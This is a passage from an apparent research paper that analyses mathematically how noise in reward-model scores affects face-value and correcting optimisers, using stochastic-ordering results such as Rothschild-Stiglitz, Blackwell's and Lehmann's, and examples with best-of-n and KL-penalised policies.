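Now take two values $L<L'$, with the same true rewards and the same $\eta_i$. Let $J$ be the choice under $L$ and $J'$ the choice under $L'$. Each choice is at least as good as the other by its own criterion:

$$L R_J+\eta_J\;\ge\;L R_{J'}+\eta_{J'},$$
$$L' R_{J'}+\eta_{J'}\;\ge\;L' R_J+\eta_J .$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels every $\eta$ and leaves

$$(L'-L)(R_{J'}-R_J)\ge 0 .$$

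So $R_{J'}\ge R_J$, and the smaller noise scale gives at least as high a true reward in every realisation. Every principal with increasing utility therefore weakly prefers the smaller scale.

In the earlier example, the candidates are worth 2, 5 and 6, with errors of +5, 0 and −2. Multiplying the errors by $s$ gives scores of $2+5s$, $5$ and $6-2s$. The optimiser picks the candidate worth 6 when $s$ is below 0.5, the one worth 5 when $s$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the one worth 2 for any larger $s$. The true reward of its choice therefore only falls as $s$ grows.

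The proof holds for any number of candidates and any joint distribution of the errors, as long as one constant multiplies them all. The errors can be skewed, biased, correlated with one another or with the true rewards, and larger for some candidates than for others. If they average zero, multiplying them by a constant greater than one is a mean-preserving spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz's order then ranks the two reward models correctly, and even principals who don't mind risk agree with the ranking. Independent normal errors with a common variance are an example, since any two such distributions differ only in scale.

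A version of the argument works for a KL budget, where the optimiser picks a policy from a fixed set. Replacing $R_i$ and $\eta_i$ in the inequalities with their averages under each policy shows that a smaller noise scale gives at least as high a mean true reward. The proof does not extend to a KL penalty, because larger errors can then also push the policy further from the starting model.

### Spreads that help

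Two reward models rarely differ only in the scale of their errors, and a mean-preserving spread of the errors that isn't just a change of scale can be harmless or even helpful.

An error that all candidates share does not change which one the optimiser picks. If a reward model adds the same random amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt, each answer's error becomes a mean-preserving spread of what it was, possibly with a very large variance, but the same answer still scores highest. Smith and Winkler's paper has a related example, in which two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and on average the winner looks better than it is. If the two errors are always equal, the overestimate averages zero. Errors affect the choice only through the differences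 between them, which the distribution of a single error does not determine.

For an example of a spread that helps, suppose option A is worth 0 and has an exact score, while option B is worth 0.9 and its score has an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. B then scores 1.9 or −0.1. The optimiser picks B only when B scores 1.9, so the mean true reward is 0.45.

We now replace the error of +1 with a lottery that gives +3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, and the error of −1 with one that gives −3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Each lottery has the same mean as the error it replaces, so the new error is riskier by the 1970 definition. It is 0 with probability 2/3, and +3 or −3 with probability 1/6 each. B now loses to A only when the error is −3, so the optimiser picks B with probability 5/6.

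Adding independent noise of +0.5 or −0.5 to the original error also helps. The total error is then −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 or +1.5 with equal probability, and only −1.5 puts B below A.

| Error in B's score | Variance | Chance of picking B | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| +1 or −1, plus independent +0.5 or −0.5 | 1.25 | 3/4 | 0.675 |
| 0, or occasionally +3 or −3 | 3 | 5/6 | 0.75 |

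The principal receives either 0 or 0.9, so anyone who prefers more to less wants a higher chance of picking B. This ranks the three errors in the opposite order to their variances.

The optimiser chooses wrongly whenever the error is below −0.9, so an error of −3 does no more damage than an error of −1. Enlarging errors that already reverse the order therefore does no further harm, while moving others back above −0.9 corrects the choice. The chance of a mistake is $F(-0.9)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the error. Rothschild and Stiglitz's integral conditions constrain only the areas under such functions, so a riskier error can still have a lower $F(-0.9)$.

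The result does not depend on A's score being free of error. If both options have independent errors of +1 or −1, equally likely, the optimiser picks the worse option 25% of the time. If each error is instead 0 with probability 80%, and +5 or −5 with probability 10% each, it picks the worse option 17% of the time.

The same effect can make it harmful to collect more data. Suppose a developer collects several independent scores for B, each with an error of 0 or ±3, and averages them. Averaging is a mean-preserving contraction of the error, so it reduces the variance. With one score, the optimiser goes wrong 17% of the time. With two, it goes wrong 25% of the time, because one error of −3 and one of 0 still average −1.5, and there are now two chances to get a −3. With three, it goes wrong 30% of the time. The rate doesn't fall below 17% until there are four scores, when it drops to 9%, because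 the average error is then below −0.9 only if errors of −3 outnumber errors of +3 by at least two.

This can also happen when errors are not limited to a few discrete values. Compare a reward model whose error in B's score is normal with standard deviation 1 to one that is exact 90% of the time and otherwise has a normal error with standard deviation 10. The second error is a mean-preserving spread of the first, with ten times the variance. If B is better by 0.9, the first model leads to a mistake 18% of the time and the second less than 5% of the time. If B is better by 3, the first leads to a mistake 0.1% of the time and the second 4% of the time. Which reward model is better depends on how far apart the options are, and principals with the same options would all agree.

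### Errors with a single peak

In the example with extra noise of ±0.5, the noise carried no information about B, so the noisier score is a garbling of the original. The noise helped because the original errors clustered just beyond the point where they reversed the order of the options. With two options, noise like this cannot help if the error in the score difference is symmetric around zero and has a single peak there.

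Let B be better than A by $d>0$, and let $D=\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B$ be the error in the difference between their scores. The optimiser wrongly picks A when $D>d$. Suppose we add to $D$ independent noise that is symmetric around zero, so that shifts of $+z$ and $-z$ are equally likely for every $z>0$.

A shift of $+z$ creates new mistakes in the cases where $D$ lies between $d-z$ and $d$. A shift of $-z$ repairs old mistakes in the cases where $D$ lies between $d$ and $d+z$. These two intervals are equally wide, and the midpoint of the first is closer to zero. If $D$ is symmetric and single-peaked, the interval closer to the peak contains at least as much probability, so the noise creates at least as many mistakes as it repairs:

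$$P(d-z<D\le d)\;\ge\;P(d<D\le d+z).$$

This holds for every gap $d$ and every shift $z$. Extra noise therefore never raises the chance of picking the better option, and it lowers that chance whenever the inequality is strict for some shift the noise can produce. If the errors are independent of the true rewards, this also holds when the gap is random, and for every principal with increasing utility. The inequality fails in the ±1 example. With $d=0.9$ and $z=0.5$, the interval from 0.4 to 0.9 contains no probability, while the interval from 0.9 to 1.4 contains the peak at 1.

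The condition is fairly mild. If the two errors are independent draws from the same single-peaked distribution, their difference is symmetric and single-peaked even when the distribution is skewed. If they come from different distributions, it is enough for both to be symmetric and single-peaked. According to Wolfe (1978), Aurel Wintner proved this in 1936. Symmetry is needed because the sum of two independent single-peaked quantities can have more than one peak. A. I. Lapin claimed otherwise in 1947, and a textbook repeated the claim. K. L. Chung found the error while translating the book. The extra noise is symmetric whenever both scores receive independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape.

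The condition may no longer hold after one round of noise. For example, adding ±5 to a difference with a narrow peak at zero produces two peaks, and another round of noise can then help. If each addition is symmetric and single-peaked, the total remains symmetric and single-peaked by Wintner's theorem, so every round either does harm or has no effect.

Engineers who study the detection of weak signals call this phenomenon stochastic resonance. Kay (2000), in *Can detectability be improved by adding noise?*, showed that adding independent noise can improve a detector that does not make the best use of its data. Chen, Varshney and colleagues (2007), in *Theory of the Stochastic Resonance Effect in Signal Detection*, worked out the best noise to add. Their example is a detector that reports a signal whenever its measurement is positive, the same rule as picking the higher of two scores. The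 signal has strength 1, and the background noise has two peaks, at +3 and −3.

Without added noise, this detector catches the signal 51% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 50%. Adding normal noise of the best size raises the detection rate to 58%, and the best symmetric noise raises it to 67%, without increasing false alarms. But Chen and colleagues find that no added noise helps when the background noise is wide enough for its two peaks to merge into one. *On the Improvability and Non-improvability of Detection via Additional Independent Noise* (Bayram and Gezici, 2009) proves a similar result for normal noise. If the detector's threshold lies midway between the average measurements with and without the signal, independent noise cannot raise the detection rate without also raising the false-alarm rate.

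Developers have no reason to add noise to a reward model for such gains, because using the existing scores better achieves more. The examples matter because a developer comparing two reward models, or two ways of collecting ratings, may find that the noisier one performs better. An error distribution with two peaks is plausible when, for example, a judge reads an ambiguous instruction in one of two ways and marks an answer up or down depending on the reading.

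### More than two candidates

The proof for two options doesn't directly extend to best-of-$n$, because it compares a single difference with a single gap. In 1955, T. W. Anderson proved an inequality about symmetric single-peaked distributions in several dimensions, and *Unimodality and dominance for symmetric random vectors* (Kanter, 1977) developed a notion of single-peakedness for random vectors that is preserved when independent vectors are added. But Anderson's inequality concerns regions that are symmetric around zero, and the set of errors under which the optimiser finds the best of many candidates is not symmetric.

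A stricter ordering of noise does work for any number of candidates. Under it, one distribution is more dispersed than another if every pair of its quantiles is at least as far apart as the corresponding pair in the other. For example, the 20th and 80th percentiles are 1.68 apart in the standard normal distribution and 3.37 apart in a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation.

Suppose the candidates' errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, unrelated to the true rewards. To turn them into draws from a more dispersed continuous distribution, move each error to the same percentile of the new distribution, so that an error at the 30th percentile of the old one goes to the 30th percentile of the new one. This stretching never brings two errors closer together or changes their order. Let $J$ be the winner before the stretch, and let $i$ be any candidate with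 a higher true reward. Candidate $i$ lost because

$$\varepsilon_J-\varepsilon_i\;\ge\;R_i-R_J>0 .$$

After the stretch, the left-hand side is at least as large, so $i$ still does not overtake $J$. Apart from ties, which have probability zero, the new winner is either $J$ or something worse. The more dispersed error therefore gives the principal a first-order dominated outcome for every $n$ and every increasing utility.

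This result also shows when independent noise does harm in best-of-$n$. Klaassen (1985) proves in *Strong Unimodality* that adding any independent noise spreads the quantiles of a distribution if and only if the distribution is strongly unimodal, meaning that its sum with any independent single-peaked quantity is also single-peaked. The normal, logistic and uniform distributions all have this property. If a reward model's errors are independent draws from one of them, extra independent noise can't help a face-value optimiser, even if that noise is skewed or has several peaks.

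Economists who study contests have reached a similar view of what "more noise" should mean. In a tournament, players choose how hard to work, and their ranking depends on both effort and luck. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, show that more dispersed noise reduces effort, but that higher variance, or higher risk in the sense of second-order dominance, does not in general. Their result is about how contestants respond to noise rather than how good the winner is, but in both problems an outcome depends on whether noise reverses a ranking.

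If two errors have equal means and one is more dispersed, it is a mean-preserving spread of the other, but many mean-preserving spreads are not more dispersed. For example, the error that is zero 90% of the time is a mean-preserving spread of the normal error. Its extreme percentiles are much further apart than the normal error's, but its 20th and 80th percentiles are closer together, since both are zero. The dispersive order therefore does not rank these two errors, which is right for a developer who does not know how far apart the candidates will be.

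## An optimiser that corrects for noise: the Blackwell and Lehmann orderings

A correcting optimiser knows how the true rewards and the errors are distributed and treats the scores only as evidence. It picks the output with the highest expected utility for the principal, given the scores. If a reward model scores every output 10 points too high, the optimiser subtracts 10. If the scores carry no information about the true rewards, it ignores them.

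Extra ratings can harm a face-value optimiser, which averages them in, but not a correcting optimiser, which can disregard them. Noise can still harm a correcting optimiser by making the scores less informative, though a larger error does not always have this effect.

### Blackwell's theorem

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) uses "experiment" for anything that produces an observation whose distribution depends on an unknown state. An output's score is an experiment in this sense, and the state is the output's true reward. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, for each strategy based on the second experiment there is a strategy based on the first with the same expected loss in every state.

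A score $S'$ is a garbling of a score $S$ if someone who sees only $S$ could produce $S'$ by a random procedure:

$$P(S'=s'\mid R)=\sum_s q(s'\mid s)\,P(S=s\mid R).$$

The probabilities $q$ may depend on the score $s$ but not on the true reward $R$. By Blackwell's theorem, $S$ is at least as good as $S'$ for every decision problem exactly when $S'$ is a garbling of $S$.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove, because an optimiser that has $S$ can run the random procedure itself, get a score that behaves exactly like $S'$, and then do whatever it would have done with $S'$. The other half is harder, and in 1951 Blackwell could prove it only for two states. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

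For two states, the 1951 paper also gives a test that closely resembles the integral conditions Rothschild and Stiglitz published 19 years later, and it uses the same shortfall function, $\max(y-x,0)$. Blackwell applies the test to the decision-maker's beliefs after seeing the observation, and the experiment with the more spread-out beliefs is the better one. Mean-preserving spreads of beliefs therefore rank reward models for a correcting optimiser, but a mean-preserving spread of the errors can make those beliefs either more or less spread out.

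### A wider error that reveals the truth

Consider an output worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a safe option worth 1. If the error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, an output worth 0 scores −1 or 1, and an output worth 2 scores 1 or 3. The optimiser can infer the output's value from a score of −1 or 3, so it chooses the safe option after −1 and the output after 3. A score of 1 occurs half the time and leaves both values equally likely, so either choice is worth 1 on average. The principal's expected reward is therefore $\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2=1.25$.

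Now let the error be 0 with probability 2/3, and +3 or −3 with probability 1/6 each, which is a mean-preserving spread of the first error with three times the variance. An output worth 0 now scores −3, 0 or 3, and an output worth 2 scores −1, 2 or 5. No score can come from both, so the optimiser can always work out an output's true worth from its score, and the principal gets 1.5 on average.

The optimiser needs to know the error distribution to do this, because the scores are sometimes in the wrong order. A score of 3 shows that the output is worth 0, and a score of −1 shows that it is worth 2. A face-value optimiser gets both cases wrong. Multiplying the original error by 1.5 also reveals the outputs' true values, although it makes a face-value optimiser worse off. In the table, the face-value optimiser breaks ties with a coin toss.

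| Error | Variance | Mean reward, face-value | Mean reward, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| +1.5 or −1.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0, or occasionally +3 or −3 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

The result still holds if the errors differ slightly from these values. In the last row, the scores of good and bad outputs are at least one point apart, so additional errors of less than half a point would leave them just as easy to tell apart. The result also holds when errors can take a continuous range of values. A normal error with standard deviation 1 gives the correcting optimiser 1.34 on average. An error that is zero 90% of the time and otherwise normal with standard deviation 10 has ten times the variance, yet gives it 1.45.

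### When more noise is a garbling

These examples allow the true reward only two values. If it can be any real number, and the errors are continuous and independent of it, there is a simple criterion for garbling. Boll proved in 1955 that a score with error $\varepsilon'$ is a garbling of a score with error $\varepsilon$ exactly when

$$\varepsilon' \overset{d}{=} \varepsilon+Z,\qquad Z \text{ independent of } \varepsilon .$$

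Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, reports this result and credits Stone (1961), in *Non-Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments and Their Use for Experiments Involving Location Parameters*, with finding it independently. The idea is that if some random procedure turns one score into the other at every true reward, then averaging that procedure over all shifts of the scale gives a procedure that adds noise from the same distribution to every score.

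Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition of noise has a similar form, but it requires only that $Z$ average zero at each value of $\varepsilon$, so the distribution of $Z$ may change with $\varepsilon$. In the step from an error of ±1 to an error of 0 or ±3, +1 changes by +2 or −1, and −1 changes by −2 or +1. Someone who sees only the score can't add this noise, because they can't tell which error produced a score of 1. Boll's condition does not require $Z$ to average zero, because a correcting optimiser can subtract a known bias.

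A normal error meets this condition relative to any narrower normal error. A uniform error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval, meets it relative to a narrower uniform error only if its width is a whole-number multiple of the narrower width. Suppose adding $Z$ turns a uniform error of width $w$ into one of width $W$. The density of the sum at any point is proportional to the probability that $Z$ falls in a window of width $w$ around that point. For the density to be flat, $Z$ must take its lowest value with probability $w/W$, a value $w$ higher with the same probability, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 only if $W/w$ is a whole number.

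So an error between −1 and 1 is more informative than one between −2 and 2, but Blackwell's order doesn't rank it against one between −1.5 and 1.5. The wider error must therefore be better for some decision, such as a bet on whether the true reward is even or odd. Suppose the true reward is equally likely to be any whole number in a long range. With an error between −1 and 1, each score is compatible with two neighbouring whole numbers, one even and one odd, so the score doesn't help with the bet except near the ends of the range. With an error between −1.5 and 1.5, each score is compatible with three neighbouring whole numbers, and the outer two are both even or both odd, so the better guess is right two times in three.

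Normal errors show how strict the order is. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent quantities is normal, each must be normal or constant. A non-normal error is therefore never more informative than a normal one in Blackwell's sense. Even a uniform error of width 0.001 does not rank above a normal error with a standard deviation of 1,000.

Blackwell's order is also strict for signals that don't take the form of truth plus noise. Kailin Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, gives an example that can be applied to three outputs, exactly one of which is correct. One signal identifies the correct output 99% of the time and otherwise gives no information. Another always names one of the two wrong outputs. Someone picking the correct output would succeed over 99% of the time with the first signal and 50% of the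 time with the second. But the second is better for someone who has to discard one output without losing the correct one, because it never leads to a mistake. Blackwell's order therefore doesn't rank the two signals.

### Lehmann's monotone problems

Lehmann concluded that requiring one experiment to be better for all decision problems was too strong, and proposed considering only monotone problems, which Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin had defined in 1956. In a monotone problem, the actions have an order, the best action rises with the state, and an action becomes worse the further it is from the best one. Deciding how much to invest in a project of unknown quality is usually a monotone problem, but the even-or-odd bet is not.

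Lehmann also requires that higher scores always be better evidence of higher states. For truth plus independent noise, this means that the error is strongly unimodal, or equivalently that the logarithm of its density is concave. For such errors, Lehmann's theorem states that one with distribution function $G$ is at least as good as one with distribution function $F$ in every monotone problem exactly when $F$ is more dispersed:

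$$F^{-1}(v)-F^{-1}(u)\;\ge\;G^{-1}(v)-G^{-1}(u)\qquad\text{for all } 0<u<v<1.$$

This is the same dispersive order that works for a face-value optimiser in best-of-$n$. Here it is necessary as well as sufficient.

The choice between one uncertain output and a safe option shows why quantiles matter. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, analyse this choice in terms of two error rates. Let the output be worth either a low amount or an amount $d$ higher, with the safe option in between. The optimiser accepts the output if its score is above a threshold. If the threshold lets through a share $\alpha$ of the bad outputs, the share of good outputs it rejects is

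$$\beta_F(\alpha)=F\big(F^{-1}(1-\alpha)-d\big).$$

If $\beta$ is this share, the $1-\alpha$ and $\beta$ quantiles of $F$ are exactly $d$ apart. Under the less dispersed $G$ they are at most $d$ apart, so a threshold that accepts the same share of bad outputs rejects at most a share $\beta$ of the good ones. For example, with $d=2$ and a false acceptance rate of 5%, the optimiser rejects 36% of good outputs when the error is normal with standard deviation 1, and 74% when the standard deviation is 2. If the quantile condition fails for some pair $u$ and $v$, the same reasoning in reverse gives a gap $d$ and a safe payoff at which the error with distribution $F$ is better.

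This two-value case settles the general one, because Lehmann's criterion reduces to comparing how well the experiments distinguish each pair of states. Torgersen shows this in *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection*, which generalises Lehmann's results.

The quantiles $u$ and $v$ of a uniform error of width $W$ are $(v-u)W$ apart, so a narrower uniform error is better in every monotone problem, whatever the ratio of the widths. Lehmann's order can also rank uniform errors above normal ones. A standard normal error is more dispersed than any uniform error of width up to $\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 2.5. A uniform error of width 3 still has a lower variance than the standard normal error, but the order doesn't rank the two, because the normal error's middle quantiles are closer together than the uniform error's.

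Mean-preserving spreads do not reliably rank errors even when the errors are strongly unimodal. A Laplace error has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails. One with variance 1/2 is a mean-preserving spread of the uniform error between −1 and 1, which has variance 1/3, and both are strongly unimodal. If an output is worth 0 or 1 and the safe option is worth 0.5, the optimiser chooses correctly 82% of the time with the Laplace error and 75% of the time with the uniform error. If the output is worth 0 or 2 and the safe option is worth 1, the rates are 93% with the Laplace error and 100% with the uniform error.

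When the quantile condition holds in only part of the range, the ranking also depends on the safe payoff and on the prior probability that the output is good. Di Tillio and colleagues apply this to an evaluator who knows they are seeing only the most favourable of $k$ observations. A developer who kept only the highest of $k$ ratings for each output would put a correcting optimiser in this position. The highest rating is biased upwards, but the optimiser can correct for that, so only the dispersion matters. With normal errors, the highest of several ratings is less dispersed than a single rating and therefore more informative, and as $k$ tends to infinity the optimiser can tell which of the two values is the true one. With exponential errors, the highest rating becomes less informative as $k$ grows. With Gumbel errors, selection only shifts the rating by $\log k$, so it remains as informative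 as a single rating.

Lehmann's order, like Blackwell's, can be described in terms of added noise, but Blackwell's noise depends only on the score. Yonggyun Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, shows that, when higher signals are always better evidence of higher states, one experiment is worse than another in Lehmann's sense exactly when it equals the other plus "reversely monotone" noise. This noise may depend on the true state, but it must tend to push the signal up when the state is low and down when it is high. Enlarging all errors by the same proportion adds noise of this kind. If errors grow by half, then among outputs that scored 5, one worth 4 (an error of +1) rises to 5.5, and one worth 6 (an error of −1) falls to 4.5.

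### Choosing between outputs

Accepting or rejecting a single output is a monotone problem. We can reduce the choice among several outputs to a series of monotone problems if the true rewards are independent and each score is informative only about its own output. Without this reduction, the choice doesn't look monotone, since candidates 1 to $n$ have no natural order and the state is a list of true rewards.

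Suppose we replace the error in one candidate's score with a less dispersed one and leave the other scores unchanged. The best of the other candidates offers some expected utility $t$, which does not depend on this candidate, so the optimiser chooses between this candidate and a safe payoff of $t$. By Lehmann's theorem, the less dispersed error is at least as good for every $t$. Repeating this step for each candidate shows that less dispersed errors are at least as good for any number of candidates and any increasing utility, as long as all the errors are strongly unimodal. The candidates may come from different distributions, and one may be a safe option.

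The argument also covers a KL budget over a fixed set of outputs. Since the result holds for every $t$, the estimates of expected utility under the less dispersed error are a mean-preserving spread of those under the more dispersed error. The best expected utility within the budget is a convex function of these estimates, so spreading them never lowers its average.

In plain best-of-$n$, where all candidates come from the same distribution and have the same strongly unimodal error distribution, the correcting optimiser picks the highest score. Knowing the noise distribution doesn't change its choice, but does give it a realistic estimate of the winner's value. The two optimisers can choose differently when there is a safe option, when some candidates come from a better source or have noisier scores, or when the errors are not strongly unimodal.

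The reduction fails if one output's score is also evidence about another output. In an artificial example, output A is worth an unknown whole number, and output B is worth one more than A if that number is even and one less if it is odd. If only A has a score, the choice between them is the even-or-odd bet again. A score with an error between −1 and 1 is useless, while one with an error between −1.5 and 1.5 lets the optimiser gain 1/6 on average over always picking A. Real answers to the same prompt probably do have related true rewards, though almost certainly not in this pattern. Kim extends the theory to actions with several dimensions, but the actions need a partial order that satisfies further conditions, and a batch of candidate answers has no natural order of this kind.

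Pass-or-fail checks can also fall outside Lehmann's theory. A judge that penalises unusual reasoning might pass 20% of poor answers, 80% of ordinary ones and 50% of brilliant ones. A pass is then evidence for an ordinary answer against either extreme, so it is not consistently evidence of higher quality. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, prove that a two-signal experiment of this kind is better than another experiment in all monotone problems only if the other is a garbling of it. This is also Blackwell's condition for all problems, so restricting attention to monotone problems adds no comparisons for these experiments.

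### Monitoring an agent

Economists have studied a different use of noisy signals, in which a principal can't see an agent's effort and bases the agent's pay on a signal of it, such as the result of an inspection. Son Ku Kim's *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model* (1995) found that mean-preserving spreads can rank ways of monitoring effort, including some that Blackwell's theorem can't rank. The ranking uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a signal is under one level of effort than under another, and monitoring is better when this ratio is more spread out.

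Suppose a hard worker passes inspection 90% of the time and a shirker passes 50% of the time. The shirker is then 0.56 times as likely as the hard worker to pass and 5 times as likely to fail. If a stricter inspection passes only 30% of shirkers and still 90% of hard workers, these ratios become 0.33 and 7. Weighted by a hard worker's chances of passing and failing, both pairs of ratios average 1, but the second pair is more spread out. If effort costs the worker 12 and pay can't be negative, motivating effort under the first inspection requires a bonus of 30 for passing, because effort raises the chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points. Under the stricter inspection, effort raises that chance by 60 points, so the bonus need only be 20. The average payment to a hard worker falls from 27 to 18.

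Chen extends this result to an agent who can choose among any finite number of actions and mix them. The paper compares the list of likelihood ratios, one for each alternative action, and requires every weighted sum of them to be more spread out under the better monitor. When payments have upper and lower limits, this condition holds exactly when the better monitor lets the principal induce every action the other can, and also exactly when it does so at no greater cost. The result allows any attitude to risk, but it assumes that the agent's utility is the value of the pay minus the cost of the action. Without that assumption, even Blackwell's order can rank monitors wrongly.

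This principal needs to control an action, whereas a developer choosing among finished outputs needs to estimate an unobserved variable. *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem* (Demougin and Fluet, 1998) draws this distinction. The principal can predict what the worker will do under a given pay scheme, and needs the signal to make shirking unprofitable. In one of the paper's examples, the worker's output goes through $n$ independent checks and both parties are risk-neutral. Under suitable conditions, the cheapest scheme pays a bonus only for passing every check, so one failure affects pay as much as $n$ failures. An optimiser that had to estimate the output's quality would also use the number of failures. Scoring a finished output does not change its true reward, so Kim's and Chen's results do not directly rank reward models for choosing among finished outputs.

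### Four changes in noise

Scaling up all the errors never helps the face-value optimiser, and adding independent noise never helps the correcting optimiser. Neither guarantee holds unconditionally for the other optimiser. The correcting optimiser's guarantees also assume that the optimiser knows the exact error distribution before and after the change.

| Change in the errors | Face-value optimiser | Correcting optimiser |
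|---|---|---|
| Multiply all errors by the same constant above 1 | Never helps | Can help, but not if the errors are strongly unimodal and the outputs independent |
| Add noise independent of the true rewards and existing errors | Can help, but not if the errors are independent draws from one strongly unimodal distribution and so is the added noise from any one distribution | Never helps, in any decision problem |
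| Make the errors more dispersed | Never helps if the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, unrelated to the true rewards | Can help, but not if the errors are strongly unimodal before and after and the outputs independent |
| Apply some other mean-preserving spread | Can help or harm | Can help or harm, even if the errors are strongly unimodal |

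## How the ranking changes with the strength of optimisation

Best-of-$n$ takes the highest score, however small its lead. An optimiser with a KL penalty of strength $b$ also responds to the size of the lead, because its best policy $\pi_S$ weights each output by $e^{S/b}$. To see why this policy is the best, let $Z$ be the average of $e^{S/b}$ under the starting model $\pi_0$. For any policy $\pi$,

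$$E_\pi[S]-b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=b\log Z-b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_S).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes when $\pi=\pi_S$. A smaller $b$ means stronger optimisation.

### A bonus for unreliable scores

Suppose an output's error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Before rescaling, its expected weight is

$$E\big[e^{(R+\varepsilon)/b}\,\big|\,R\big]=e^{R/b}\,e^{s^2/(2b^2)}.$$

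With $s=1$, the noise multiplies the expected weight by 1.65 at $b=1$ and by 7.39 at $b=0.5$. An exactly scored output would need $s^2/(2b)$ more points of true reward to get the same weight, which is half a point at $b=1$ and one point at $b=0.5$. The noise raises the expected weight even though the error averages zero, because the exponential function is convex. At $b=1$, for example, an error of +1 multiplies the weight by 2.72 and an error of −1 multiplies it by 0.37, for an average of 1.54.

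By the same convexity, any mean-preserving spread of an output's error raises the output's expected weight. Rothschild and Stiglitz's order therefore ranks errors by how much they make this optimiser favour an output, but we can't infer from this whether the principal gains or loses.

Suppose half of a large set of outputs have exact scores. The other half have true rewards 0.75 lower, and their scores have normal errors with $s=1$. If all the scores were exact, the worse half would get 32% of the probability at $b=1$ and 18% at $b=0.5$. With the noise, it gets 44% at $b=1$ and 62% at $b=0.5$. Stronger optimisation now favours the worse outputs because, as $b$ falls, the bonus from the noise grows faster than the penalty for their lower true reward.

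The calculation needs many outputs, so that the total weight of each half is close to its expected value. If there are only two equally good outputs and one has a symmetric error, each still has an average probability of one half.

### Equal penalties and equal budgets

When the penalty stays fixed, a noisy score can even give better results than an exact one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two options, and the better one leads by 0.5 in units of $b$. With exact scores, the optimiser picks the better option with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})=0.622$. If the lead has a mean-zero error of +1 with probability 90% and −9 with probability 10%, it becomes 1.5 or −8.5, and the probability of picking the better option becomes 0.818 or 0.0002. The average probability is 0.736, so everyone who prefers more to less prefers the noisy score.

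This can't happen with best-of-$n$, for which exact scores are always best. The KL-penalised optimiser stops at 0.622 because going further would add more to the penalty than to the reward. Noise pushes it further, raising its divergence from the starting model from 0.03 with exact scores to an average of 0.27. A developer willing to accept a divergence of 0.27 could instead keep the exact score and reduce the penalty.

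| Score | Penalty | Average KL | Chance of picking the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $b$ | 0.03 | 0.622 |
| Noisy | $b$ | 0.27 | 0.736 |
| Exact | $0.29\,b$ | 0.27 | 0.847 |

At equal average divergence, the exact score always gives a mean true reward at least as high as a noisy score does. The highest mean true reward that a policy can reach with divergence $K$ is a concave function of $K$. Noise makes the divergence vary from case to case, so by Jensen's inequality the mean true reward under noise cannot exceed the highest that a policy can reach by using the average divergence every time.

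The same distinction matters when all outputs have equally noisy scores. If there are many outputs and the errors are independent of the true rewards, the noise multiplies every expected weight by the same factor, which cancels. Let the true rewards be standard normal and the errors normal with standard deviation $s$. The policy's mean true reward is then $1/b$ whatever the noise, while its divergence is $(1+s^2)/(2b^2)$. With a budget $K$ in place of a fixed penalty, the mean true reward is

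$$\sqrt{\frac{2K}{1+s^2}}.$$

| Noise spread $s$ | Mean true reward at $b=1$ | KL at $b=1$ | Mean true reward with KL fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.45 |

A developer who tested reward models at one fixed penalty would conclude that this noise was harmless, but at a fixed budget it causes the same loss as in best-of-$n$, a factor of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Aouad and colleagues also found that exponential weighting scales similarly to best-of-$n$.

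If the developer really does value staying close to the starting model, the right measure is the mean true reward minus the penalty. Exact scores maximise it by definition. In the two-option example it falls from 0.28 to 0.10 (in units of $b$) when the score becomes noisy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that this loss is at most

$$\frac{C}{2b}\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

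Developers can measure the variance on any set of outputs they choose to label. The factor $C$ is large if the optimised policy favours outputs that are rare in that set. The bound therefore rises with the variance of the error and with the strength of optimisation, and it can be large even when the variance on typical outputs is low.

In their main example, the starting model gives a bad output 1% of the time, and the judge scores it one point above a good output when it is really worth one point less. The mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is only 0.04, but the optimised policy gives a bad output 2.7% of the time at $b=1$, 60% at $b=0.2$ and over 99% at $b=0.1$. The errors in this example do not average to zero, but unbiased errors can do similar damage if they are occasionally very large.

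### Heavy tails

The bonus for a normal error is finite at every $b$. For a Laplace error with scale $c$, the expected weight grows without limit as $b$ falls towards $c$. For an error with a power-law tail, the expected weight is infinite at every $b$, however small the typical error.

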